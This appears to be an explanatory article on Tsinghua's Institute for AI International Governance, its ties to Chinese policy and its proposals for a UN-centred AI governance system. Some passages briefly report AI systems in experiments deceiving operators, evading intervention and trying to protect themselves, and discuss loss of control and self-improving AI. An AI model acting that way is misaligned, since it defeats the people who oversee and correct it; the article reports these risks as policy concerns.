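# The Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance on how the world should govern AI

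## What is the Tsinghua institute, and how close is it to Chinese government policy?

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studies the rules, standards, safety tests and organisations through which countries deal with artificial intelligence across borders. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. People in nearly every country use them, and no world body has authority over the technology. I-AIIG's scholars think governments should work out common rules mainly at the United Nations. The Chinese government thinks so too, so readers need some idea of how much of the institute's work is independent research and how much restates official policy.

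The institute (I-AIIG) says Tsinghua approved it in April 2020. Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, heads it. The business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald introduced him as the institute's dean in November 2026, in *专访薛澜* (2026) ("Interview with Xue Lan"). Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs the academic committee. The vice deans are Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng.

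The institute publishes annual reports, research reports, books and journal papers. Recent titles on I-AIIG's home page include an annual overview for 2025, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance*, and a report on AI infrastructure that countries would build and share. The journal papers often study how governments use AI at home. According to one, citizens contact their government less when an AI system answers them, and least when that system learns from data instead of following fixed rules. I-AIIG also hosts a yearly International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, runs lectures and a newsletter, and holds a youth bootcamp on using AI for the UN's development goals. Its partners include Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Technical University of Munich and several UN agencies.

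Readers can easily mistake one person's opinion for the institute's, or the institute's for the government's. A report that I-AIIG issues under its own name is evidence of the institute's position. An article, speech or interview by Xue, Xiao or Liang is evidence of what that person thinks, or at least of what that person chose to say in that setting. Official documents and leaders' speeches are evidence of the government's position. Bylines don't always show an author's link to the institute. Xue signed a long essay of October 2026 as a Tsinghua professor and dean of Schwarzman College, the university's international master's programme, without mentioning I-AIIG. The institute's website also carries pieces by outsiders, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, so an article published there isn't necessarily the institute's view.

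### Xue Lan's official posts

Xue chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and sits on the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration, according to the biographical note that the newsletter Pekingnology attached to Xue (2026), *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. China's science ministry set up the national committee in 2019 to develop an ethical framework for AI research. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands, describe the national committee's members as ministry officials and experts from think tanks with government ties. They list I-AIIG among the institutions with scholars on the committee and count such experts as direct participants in policymaking.

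One result of this advisory work is a set of ethical norms for AI that China released in 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. In an interview on Schwarzman College's *薛澜* page, Xue said the norms would give companies a clear standard and officials a usable guideline. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that have to turn together.

These posts show that I-AIIG has access to government, and that Xue has a conflict of roles, since he comments as a scholar on policies that he and his colleagues may have helped to write. They don't show that officials dictate what the institute publishes. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that Chinese AI policymaking is contested. The science and industry ministries tend to favour lighter rules, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) favours stricter ones, and academics and companies press their own views.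 They also concluded that references to Xi Jinping's ideas in AI policy documents mostly signal loyalty to the general line and seldom determine specific measures. If they are right, a quotation from Xi at the head of an article is weaker evidence of government influence on its content than it might seem. But their evidence is mostly about domestic regulation, and a Chinese scholar can argue with a ministry's draft rule much more easily than with a diplomatic initiative that Xi announced in person.

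I-AIIG openly says that, besides doing research, it aims to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Many policy institutes elsewhere have similar aims for their own governments. A more useful test of how close I-AIIG is to government policy is how its people treat a specific Chinese policy, and the Global AI Governance Initiative is the obvious one to examine.

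### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN forwarded it to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

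The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is a short statement of principles that binds nobody. It has eleven paragraphs of recommendations. Several are ones that almost any government would sign: AI should serve human wellbeing, developers should protect personal data and avoid discrimination, and terrorists should not get hold of the technology. Others are more distinctively Chinese:

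- **Sovereignty.** Countries should respect each other's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI products abroad. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order".
- **Equal rights to the technology.** Every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and developers should share it on open-source terms. China objects to "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The text names no country, but American controls on the export of advanced chips are the plain target.
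- **Safety.** Countries should promote a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, keep AI under human control, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Major powers in particular should be prudent about military uses.
- **Procedure.** Governments should decide by consensus, move gradually, respect differences between national policies, and give developing countries more say and more assistance.

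The last paragraph ends with the most important sentence for international institutions, in which China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international institution to govern AI. The careful wording commits China to support talks but doesn't specify the institution's powers, members or start date. Read strictly, it also places only the discussions within the UN framework and leaves open where the institution would sit. This ambiguity became important in July 2026, when China and other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

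The safety passage is just as vague. It doesn't define the risk levels or specify who would do the testing and what would happen to a model that failed. Qiao-Franco and van Beek see the Initiative mainly as a diplomatic instrument that helps China claim the moral high ground, challenge the countries that restrict its access to chips, and appeal to developing countries that rarely get to shape international norms. The government has since added detail. A national standards committee published an AI safety framework in September 2024 to help implement the Initiative, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025.

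Other governments and the UN were also working on AI governance in the same months. The UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) in October 2023, and it delivered its final report in September 2024. That month UN members also adopted the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Global Dialogue) (I-AIIG, *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance*, 2026). The UN Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. By then, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) was assessing evidence for governments. Outside the UN, Britain began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in February 2026.

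### How the institute's people write about the Initiative

The institute's 2024 report with the technology company Alibaba presents the Initiative as China's proposal, which at least makes clear whose policy it is. Xiao Qian goes further in *China's vision for global AI governance*, a July commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN (Xiao, 2026). Xiao treats the Initiative as the "normative foundation" on which two other policies build in turn. The first is the 2025 Action Plan, which emphasizes training, technical exchange and common standards. The second is the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, through which China promotes AI in fields such as health care, farming and disaster prevention. Xiao argues that these uses are more pressing for many poorer countries than debates over the most advanced models.

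In the piece, Xiao mostly explains how China's documents fit together and doesn't ask whether any of them has worked. The one exception is indirect. Xiao's list of barriers that are creating new digital divides includes both export controls on chips and data localisation requirements, which oblige companies to keep data inside a country's borders. China has such requirements too, but Xiao doesn't make the connection. CGTN adds the usual note that the opinions are the author's own.

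Xue's fullest comment on the Initiative came on 27 April 2026, in an interview with three scholars that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran as *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026) ("Improving the Global Governance of AI"). The series it belonged to has the job of studying and implementing Xi Jinping Thought. Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* gives the interview in English. Asked what stood in the way of carrying out the Initiative, Xue named three obstacles:

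1. Countries disagree on basic matters: how to understand the risks of AI, which red lines to draw, and how to balance innovation against caution.
2. Technical breakthroughs come before the rules for them, so governance is always catching up. Xue mentioned generative AI and AI in robots as areas where rules are missing or out of date.
3. The UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and national governments all write guidelines, with no one coordinating them. Xue called the result a "complex of mechanisms", the Chinese version of what political scientists call a regime complex: a set of overlapping bodies and rules with no single authority above them. Countries end up in a "maze of rules" that is expensive to follow and achieves little.

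This is a sensible diagnosis, and others at the institute share it. Liang made much the same complaint about slow governance and weak consensus when Chinese science associations launched a separate initiative, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. But all three obstacles Xue named lie outside the Initiative. Xue did not ask whether the Initiative's vagueness about testing makes disagreement over red lines harder to settle, or whether one more Chinese initiative adds to the maze.

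### Does such writing test policy or only explain it?

A sceptic can make a strong case that I-AIIG's members are explaining official policy to the public, since Chinese officials wanted that kind of writing. At a standards conference in early November 2023, an official of the Cyberspace Administration proposed organising research and discussion on the Initiative and promoting it "across various platforms and occasions", according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. He was speaking to people who write technical standards, so his remarks don't prove that the government instructed Tsinghua, but they do show that it meant scholarly discussion to help promote the Initiative.

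The best evidence that the institute is close to government policy is *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), published in August 2026 on the theory page of People's Daily. Chen Ying works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought, and each of the article's four parts opens with a quotation from Xi. Xue and Chen credit him with a blueprint for Chinese AI that dates back to a 2014 speech. They describe China's regulation as a model that neither stifles innovation nor lets risks build up, and they mention no case in which it has done either.

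Even so, parts of the article are recognisably Xue's own and worth reading despite its frame. Its explanation of why developing countries lag repeats his April interview almost point for point, citing weak education and research, too few trained people and poor infrastructure. The article also reports that AI systems in experiments have deceived their operators, evaded intervention and tried to protect themselves, which is much more specific than anything in the Initiative.

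Xue also speaks differently to different audiences, though he has voiced his sharper worries about AI in China as well as abroad. Three days after the April interview appeared, he joined American and Chinese scholars in warning about potential existential risks from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In People's Daily that week he had discussed risk in general terms. But in a late July interview with the same newspaper, which Pekingnology translated as *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he called loss of control the most concerning type of AI risk. He described AI that improves itself without human engineers as a stage "that must be avoided". Within a few paragraphs of this warning he also praised Xi's vision and foresight, and there's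 no obvious reason to think that only one of the two is sincere.

On institutions, too, Xue is blunter than Chinese diplomats. In the October essay, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The Current State and Opportunities of Global AI Governance"), Xue (2026) judges the results of every existing mechanism unsatisfactory. He doubts that the UN has the resources to put decisions into practice, or procedures fast enough to keep up with the technology. His proposals, which officials could act on, include mutual recognition of safety evaluations, under which one country would accept another's test results for an AI model, and a channel for the United States and China to notify each other of risks from their most advanced models. The Initiative contains no proposals this specific. A 2024 journal paper by Jia, Yu and Xue, as summarised by Qiao-Franco and van Beek, similarly called for public reporting and peer review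 between countries. Peer review would presumably expose China's own practice to foreign scrutiny.

In the October essay, however, Xue criticises the UN, the summits, the European Union for delaying parts of its AI Act, India for starting a rival safety network and, without naming it, the United States for presenting a technology blockade as governance. He portrays China as the country with the answers. He also warns that if different bodies handle different parts of the problem without rules for how one body's decisions count in another, the division of labour will only make the fragmentation worse. This applies to China's new organisation as much as to any other, but he does not make that connection himself.

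The sceptic is right that I-AIIG's members are a poor guide to whether Chinese policy works, because in these writings they don't examine its failures. But they are a much better guide to what that policy might become, because they fill in details that the official texts leave out, and at least one of them sits on the committee that advises the government.

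## Why does it want the United Nations at the centre?

I-AIIG wants governments to settle the main rules for AI at the UN because nearly every country belongs to it. Chinese officials and scholars call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, meaning the main but not the only place where countries negotiate. Xue Lan, Xiao Qian and their colleagues have made different parts of the case in interviews, articles and reports. Their argument has five premises, some of which support the conclusion much better than others.

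### From shared risks to a main channel

In the interview that Tracking People's Daily translated, Xue said that a technical flaw in one country could set off chain reactions around the world. He concluded that countries should develop safety technology together, write common standards and coordinate in emergencies. His argument explains why countries need to cooperate, but not why they need the UN to do it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Global AI governance* that so few places can build or regulate advanced AI that a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to contain the main risks. They left aside whether the rest of the world would accept such a deal as legitimate.

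Rules also lag behind the technology. I-AIIG's annual report, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), calls AI a "moving governance target" because regulators depend on settled knowledge and stable procedures, while the abilities and risks of AI systems keep changing. On its own, this is an argument against the UN, where negotiations are slow. It favours a main channel only if the alternative is many separate bodies that also lag.

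Xue thinks that is the alternative. When he calls AI governance a regime complex (机制复合体), he is criticising the overlap. Xiao describes the conflicting standards, duplicated compliance work and uncertainty it creates for companies and regulators. Political scientists generally use the term more neutrally, and some think such an arrangement suits AI well.

The fourth premise concerns trust, and Xue compares AI with climate change. Governments reached agreement on the climate when relations between them were fairly good, but AI took off just as geopolitical tension was rising. The leading countries in AI are therefore "competitors", not "cooperators". He blames "a few countries" that wall off their technology and talent, a phrase that in Chinese commentary usually means the United States and its allies. Xue doesn't say so, but it seems clear that if the leading states are rivals, none of them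 can write rules that the others will accept.

Finally, poorer countries are missing from the forums where others make the rules. Xiao drew on the UN Scientific Panel's work to make the point that the divide is increasingly about who can shape AI's future, and less about who can use it. Xue adds a cultural concern in his October 2026 essay. Developers train the main models mostly on text in English and a few other languages, so in his view countries of the Global South risk having others define them. He sees their demands for "sovereign AI", meaning systems under national control, as a defensive reaction.

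Xue concludes from these premises that countries should "firmly support" the UN as the main channel, including its scientific panel and its global dialogue, while also using other forums. The argument is strong on legitimacy, since no other body has a comparable membership, but much weaker on whether the UN could get anything done. Including countries also doesn't guarantee their interest. Song Guoyou of Fudan University, who took part in the same interview, observed that some countries with little AI of their own aren't keen to help build a global system because they haven't yet felt the technology's effects.

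### The 2024 report with Alibaba

The institute made an early and much longer statement of its position in July 2024, in *Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach (Draft for Comments)*, written with Alibaba. Two of the four authors worked at the company and two at the institute, and the vice deans, Xiao and Liang Zheng, reviewed the text. It cites two journal papers from that year that Xue co-wrote. One, by Xue and Zhao Jing, analysed international AI governance through the characteristics of the technology and the attributes of each issue. The other, by Jia Kai, Yu Hanzhi and Xue, examined the current system's deficits and directions for reform, and called for peer review between countries. Starting from the attributes of each issue leads naturally towards different bodies for different issues, which was Xue's position by October 2026.

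At the start of their joint report, I-AIIG and Alibaba judged that generative AI was just moving from being a tool to being a product. It was useful for office work, search and coding, but companies hardly used it for core tasks such as medical diagnosis or precision manufacturing. They also observed that governments seemed to agree on the dangers of advanced AI because they used similar words, which was possible only because nobody had yet defined the main risks. That agreement may not last once governments start drafting rules.

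Their guiding idea was "governance for development", and they wrote that "not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk". They thought the world was converging on this idea, citing the European Union, which had loosened its AI Act late in the negotiations under pressure from France and Germany. They asked regulators to be patient, letting markets find uses for AI instead of choosing them in advance, and not treating possible risks as if they had already arrived. They thought existing rules could deal with older kinds of AI, but newer kinds needed a flexible framework.

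I-AIIG and Alibaba recommended that countries first set up an open platform under the UN for dialogue among governments, scholars, companies and the public. The broad consensus reached there would be the "basis and precondition" for bilateral talks and other cooperation. They also wanted the UN to produce conventions and standards, and proposed a standing scientific panel. Countries would share computing, data and testing platforms, exchange information about risks, and negotiate over cross-border data flows and the mutual recognition of evaluation results.

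Alibaba sells cloud computing and develops its own AI models, so it stood to gain from light regulation, open markets and easier data flows, which would all help it sell abroad. The text also openly promotes the company. According to one box, Alibaba's latest model beat GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese and its open-source model outperformed Meta's. Another passage credits cloud companies, "including Alibaba Cloud", with making computing cheaper and its distribution fairer.

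The conflict of interest matters most where I-AIIG and Alibaba write that only those who develop and use AI can directly perceive its risks. A footnote supports this with the number of graphics processors at two universities. Stanford's Sherlock cluster had just over 700 and a Harvard institute had 600, which the footnote puts at about 3% of Microsoft's largest cluster. Although these figures show that universities couldn't build the largest models, that doesn't make companies the best judges of their own products. The figures could equally support giving independent testers more computing power.

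These grounds don't justify dismissing the whole report. A cloud company has no obvious commercial reason to want UN talks to come before bilateral ones, or to want an emergency channel between governments. The demand for fair market access also matches the Chinese government's objections to American export controls, so we can't tell from the text whether it came from the company or from official policy. But the advice to wait before regulating needs support from someone who doesn't sell AI.

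In its 2025 annual report, which names no company as co-author, I-AIIG complained that policymakers wrongly treat development and governance as opposites and end up with "development first, governance later". It called investment in safety "severely underfunded" and wanted companies to turn their voluntary promises into commitments that outsiders could audit. I-AIIG and Alibaba had welcomed an earlier softening of the EU's rules as a sign of consensus, but by October 2026 Xue was describing a further delay as backsliding. AI changed a great deal in those two years, so Alibaba's absence may not be the reason for the shift. Still, the later texts are better evidence of what the institute thinks about regulation.

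### A yardstick for governments

The annual report is less optimistic about the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue, which I-AIIG called the highest-level platform for talks grounded in scientific evidence. But it noted that both are largely advisory and depend on voluntary cooperation, and that their influence will be limited unless they can take or enforce decisions. It also found that the G20 had produced little beyond statements of principle, and that bodies led by developing countries, such as BRICS and the African Union, were short of money and infrastructure. The institute described the year as one of "superficial prosperity", with many meetings and few results.

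After this diagnosis one might expect a plan to strengthen the UN, but none of the four recommendations mentions it. I-AIIG advised governments to:

- try out flexible regulation, for example in "sandboxes" where companies test products under supervision;
- hold regular bilateral and multilateral talks on subjects where even rivals share an interest, such as safety and basic science;
- give scientists and industry bodies a larger part in setting technical standards and red lines;
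- develop a common, quantified way to assess how well each country governs AI.

The last of these led to the World AI Capacity Index, which Xue presented as a consultation draft in Shanghai in July 2026. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), the index covers 92 countries. It defines AI capacity as the ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value, and it assesses knowledge creation, technology diffusion, value generation, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning. I-AIIG found large gaps between countries. AI was developing faster than governance in many of them, and regulatory institutions and participation in international standard-setting were unevenly spread.

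The institute hopes that shared measurements will give diplomats common facts to argue from and help them find where national rules clash. That's plausible. Combining development and governance in a single model makes sense if the two support each other, but it risks giving a respectable overall score to a country with strong technology and weak regulation. The 92 countries covered are also less than half of the UN's membership, and the poorest countries, whose absence from rule-making is part of the case for the UN, tend to have the least data. Governments that score badly may also be slow to accept a rating from a university in Beijing.

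### Xue's layers and "interface rules"

Xue reorganised the argument in the October essay around four contradictions in the present system:

1. There are many bodies but few binding rules. The UN has legitimacy but carries things out poorly, AI summits set agendas but bind nobody, and industry self-regulation is flexible but not accountable to the public. What's missing is a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to act.
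2. The major powers are drifting into rival camps.
3. Computing power, data, models and skilled people are concentrated in a few countries and companies.
4. Safety principles lack technical support. National safety institutes work in separate groups with separate tests, so nobody can check one country's verdict on a model against another's.

Xue was unusually urgent about the last point. He called the shortage of shared safety tools a question of survival and mentioned Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that can find serious software vulnerabilities by itself.

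Xue proposes a system of layers. The UN, which has the widest membership, would concentrate on capacity building and other core functions. Standards organisations and national research institutes would handle technical matters such as test methods. The great powers or small groups of countries would discuss the most sensitive subjects among themselves. Xue sees WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, as a step towards the missing middle layer.

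The UN would still be the main channel in this scheme, but much less would go through it. The order has changed too. In 2024 I-AIIG and Alibaba wanted a UN consensus first, with bilateral talks building on it. Xue now writes that agreements among great powers have often been the cornerstone of global institutions, and he treats relations between China and the United States as a key variable. This is a more realistic view of where power over AI lies, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement in the April interview that a few technologically strong countries can't decide the rules, because an agreement that Washington and Beijing had already made would leave other countries little to do except accept or reject it.

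Xue calls for "interface rules" between the layers to stop them from adding to the fragmentation. As examples, he asks, without answering, how the UN process would recognise a testing standard from an international standards organisation and how the results of great-power talks would become multilateral rules.

To see how hard the first question is, suppose countries want a common safety test for whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help.

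1. **Writing the test.** A committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) agrees on the target networks, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. Companies supply many of the experts. Roberts and colleagues warn that companies have the least to gain from strict protections, so the committee might set the danger level too high.
2. **Running it.** A safety institute in the developer's home country tests the model and reports that it passed. An institute in a rival country wants to see the full records or repeat the test. The records may describe attacks that would work in practice, and the developer doesn't want to give a rival state access to the model. Between the United States and China, the process could easily stop here.
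3. **Taking it to the UN.** Suppose a dozen friendly countries accept the result anyway. The UN Scientific Panel could cite it and the UN Global Dialogue could discuss it, but both are advisory. Neither could oblige a regulator to accept the test. To change that, governments would have to negotiate a new mandate, and those that distrust the testing institute could hold it up.
4. **Keeping up.** By the time they finish, the developer has probably released another model.

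The UN would have a better chance if it endorsed the test method once and left individual results to the institutes. Even then, someone would have to decide when the method had become too easy, and a body that works by consensus is poorly suited to revising a technical test every few months.

### Objections to a UN-centred system

Xue and other Chinese supporters of the main channel have largely accepted the complaint that the UN is slow. Jiang and Jiang (2026), in *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, see constraints inside the organisation as well as challenges from outside, and want China to help the UN improve its procedures. Xue's answer is to give the UN work that countries can agree on. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which more than 140 countries had co-sponsored.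 Progress is slower on more contentious subjects. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention in 2014 and were still trying to develop rules a decade later.

Consensus also doesn't guarantee action. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on its policy tools. That weakens Xue's reply, because helping governments use such tools is the kind of capacity building he would leave to the UN.

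Some Western scholars doubt that AI governance needs a centre at all. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gave three reasons why a regime complex suits AI. Different institutions can work on different problems at once, membership can vary with the subject, and countries can make progress without waiting for a treaty. The paper also acknowledged that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work, and let governments choose the forum they like best or create rival ones. Roberts and colleagues likewise recommended better coordination among existing bodies as the most realistic course.

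Although Xue criticises the "maze of rules", his layered scheme is itself a regime complex, since nothing stands above the layers. He adds a demand for interface rules, and he and the Western scholars now differ mainly over how prominent the UN should be. The Carnegie Endowment would use the UN where broad participation helps and rely on smaller coalitions elsewhere. I-AIIG has a stronger reason to keep the UN prominent, because it thinks poorer countries have a right to help write the rules even where a small group could act faster.

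The United States is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A system without the United States would lack authority over the companies that build many of the most capable models. Part of the American objection doesn't apply to what the institute now proposes, because an advisory panel, a dialogue and training programmes don't control anyone. It does apply to the conventions that I-AIIG and Alibaba wanted in 2024, which would bind the countries that joined them. Xue's layers could help in part, since American officials could negotiate directly with China on the most dangerous models without accepting a larger role for the UN. But those officials would still have no reason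 to let the results become part of UN rules.

Critics can also argue that equal votes favour China's diplomacy. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries, and China offers many of them technology, training and open-source models. Xue nearly confirms this in the October essay. He recommends Chinese cooperation abroad in farming, health care and education, and cites a Chinese weather-warning system that already operates in 30 countries. He says such work has considerable strategic value and will strengthen support for China's positions on governance.

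The institute's people defend equal votes on grounds of fairness. Countries differ in size and ability, but AI affects all of them, so they argue that all should take part equally. This is a good reason to give small countries a vote, but it doesn't answer the worry about how China wins those votes. A better answer to that worry is that other countries can compete for them. In March 2024, four months before the Chinese resolution, more than 120 countries co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly also adopted by consensus.

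## What kind of international AI body does it want?

I-AIIG has asked for an international body that assesses the science of AI, and its dean, Xue Lan, now sees promise in WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai. Neither would have inspectors or the power to punish a country. People can miss this when they compare AI bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which do quite different jobs. The IPCC assesses published research and leaves policy to governments. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report countries to the UN Security Council for breaking their commitments. Other options are a body that brings governments together to talk, or one that helps poorer countries acquire skills and equipment.

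### A scientific panel

In their 2024 report, I-AIIG and Alibaba proposed building on the UN Advisory Body to create a committee similar to the IPCC. It would have working groups, meet regularly, carry out studies and publish reports with practical advice for governments. The UN had convened the Advisory Body, which had 39 members from 33 countries, for only 12 months, so the proposal amounted to giving it a permanent successor. I-AIIG and Alibaba also wanted scientists to work on the difficult question of red lines for AI, such as a system starting to deceive people. Some experts had tried to draw these lines, but it would take more research to settle what they cover and how to enforce them.

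Two months later the Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The UN's press release called these "light institutional mechanisms". These cover assessment, convening and capacity building, but not inspection. The members discussed an international AI agency but didn't recommend one. They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

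The UN General Assembly approved both the panel and the dialogue without a vote, and the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and it can create working groups as needed.

The UN Scientific Panel looks a lot like what I-AIIG and Alibaba wanted, with some differences. Its members are individuals, whereas the IPCC's are governments, which approve the summaries of its reports. According to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, the panel has to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research a year. That's quicker than the IPCC, which takes several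 years over each round of reports, but it doesn't provide the ready-to-use advice that I-AIIG and Alibaba had in mind. The UN also limits the panel to non-military AI, so it can't help with military misuse, which I-AIIG and Alibaba had named as one of the dangers that governments most need to agree on.

The likeness doesn't show that the institute influenced the UN. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was already citing the IPCC as a possible model in 2023. That year Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. A workshop paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew on the experience of climate change to argue for a shared scientific understanding. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel resulted directly from the Advisory Body's recommendation. I-AIIG and Alibaba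 cited the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, so the UN may have had some influence on the institute.

The United States objected even to a panel that can't prescribe anything. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, an American diplomat said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members opaquely. A government that objects to a yearly summary of research seems unlikely to let UN inspectors into American AI companies.

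### Would an AI version of the nuclear agency work?

The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi supported Guterres's call for a new UN entity inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC in *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (Zeng, 2023), an article for the state-run newspaper Global Times. He signed the article as director of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and mentioned no post at I-AIIG, so the proposal is his and not the institute's.

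The three models don't form a single design, since an organisation that summarises research needs none of the access that an inspector does. Zeng went on to describe mostly coordination. The UN would be the hub of a network of overlapping bodies, with no hierarchy among them. It would coordinate their work and guide the major AI powers, while the bodies also organised themselves. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, Zeng wanted countries to experiment and revise their rules as they learned. He also wanted more groups working on AI, under the G20, BRICS and the Belt and Road programme, among others. Xue later complained about this kind of proliferation, though his own layered scheme shares Zeng's idea of a network.

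At one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries issued a statement calling for something closer to an enforcement body. This international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and make sure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions, including the registration of advanced models. Over time it could also help verify that countries were applying their safety rules. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, both on I-AIIG's academic committee, signed as individuals, but their signatures show that people close to the institute have been willing to support a body that does much more than a scientific panel.

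Ryan Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay from late 2023, gave three reasons why the IAEA is a poor model:

- Nuclear energy depends on reactors and fissile material, which inspectors can find and count. The data, algorithms and knowledge behind AI spread much more easily.
- A handful of states dominate nuclear technology, but companies lead in AI.
- China, Russia and the United States all regard the spread of nuclear weapons as harmful, whereas experts still argue about the long-term risks of AI.

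The point about physical material is weaker than it was, because developers train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which inspectors could examine during training. But inspectors would have very little to examine once a company released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, as Chinese companies do with some of their best models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released just before WAICO's launch, ranked in the top three on one index and was free to download and modify. An agency could try to test such models before release, but it couldn't recall them afterwards.

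### Adapting the bodies that already exist

Nabil, who worked for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American think tank, concluded that the UN should start AI projects inside its existing agencies. Autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' lack of computing power are problems of arms control, human rights and development respectively. One agency with a vague mandate would struggle with all of them, and its members would disagree about which should take priority. Even a narrow subject can divide UN members. In late 2023, India and Russia voted against a first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Nabil preferred voluntary frameworks, technical help for governments with few experts, and a larger role for the UN's telecommunications agency in writing standards. He accepted that some problems might eventually need a new institution.

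In practice, I-AIIG's work with the UN has looked much like this. The institute hosts a hub that Tsinghua and the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching organisation, launched in spring 2026. According to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice dean, coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of the UN university's institute in Macau. They plan joint studies on monitoring risks and evaluating ethics, internships, and a dual master's degree for people who want to work in international organisations. If the degree goes ahead, it could affect AI governance more than another declaration would, because many governments have few officials who understand the technology. A Chinese university close to its government would also be training some of the UN's future staff. American and European universities have done the same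 for decades, so this isn't sinister in itself, but other governments may well notice.

The institute also takes part in the UN's discussions. At a consultation on the UN Global Dialogue in March 2026, Xue called the process "both timely and important" and asked for a balance between controlling risks and promoting development, according to I-AIIG. He wanted national approaches to work together, but he didn't propose a new body in the remarks the institute published.

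Xue was more specific in Geneva on 6 July, at an official side event of the first UN Global Dialogue. I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ran the event for nearly 200 people (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). Xue asked governments to create "safe zones" in which scientists from rival countries could keep working together on subjects such as AI safety. He objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality, and called for more money for exchanges and joint research and for closer collaboration between national safety institutions. Governments could do all this without founding an organisation, although their export-control and security officials would have to agree on what researchers in a "safe zone" may share.

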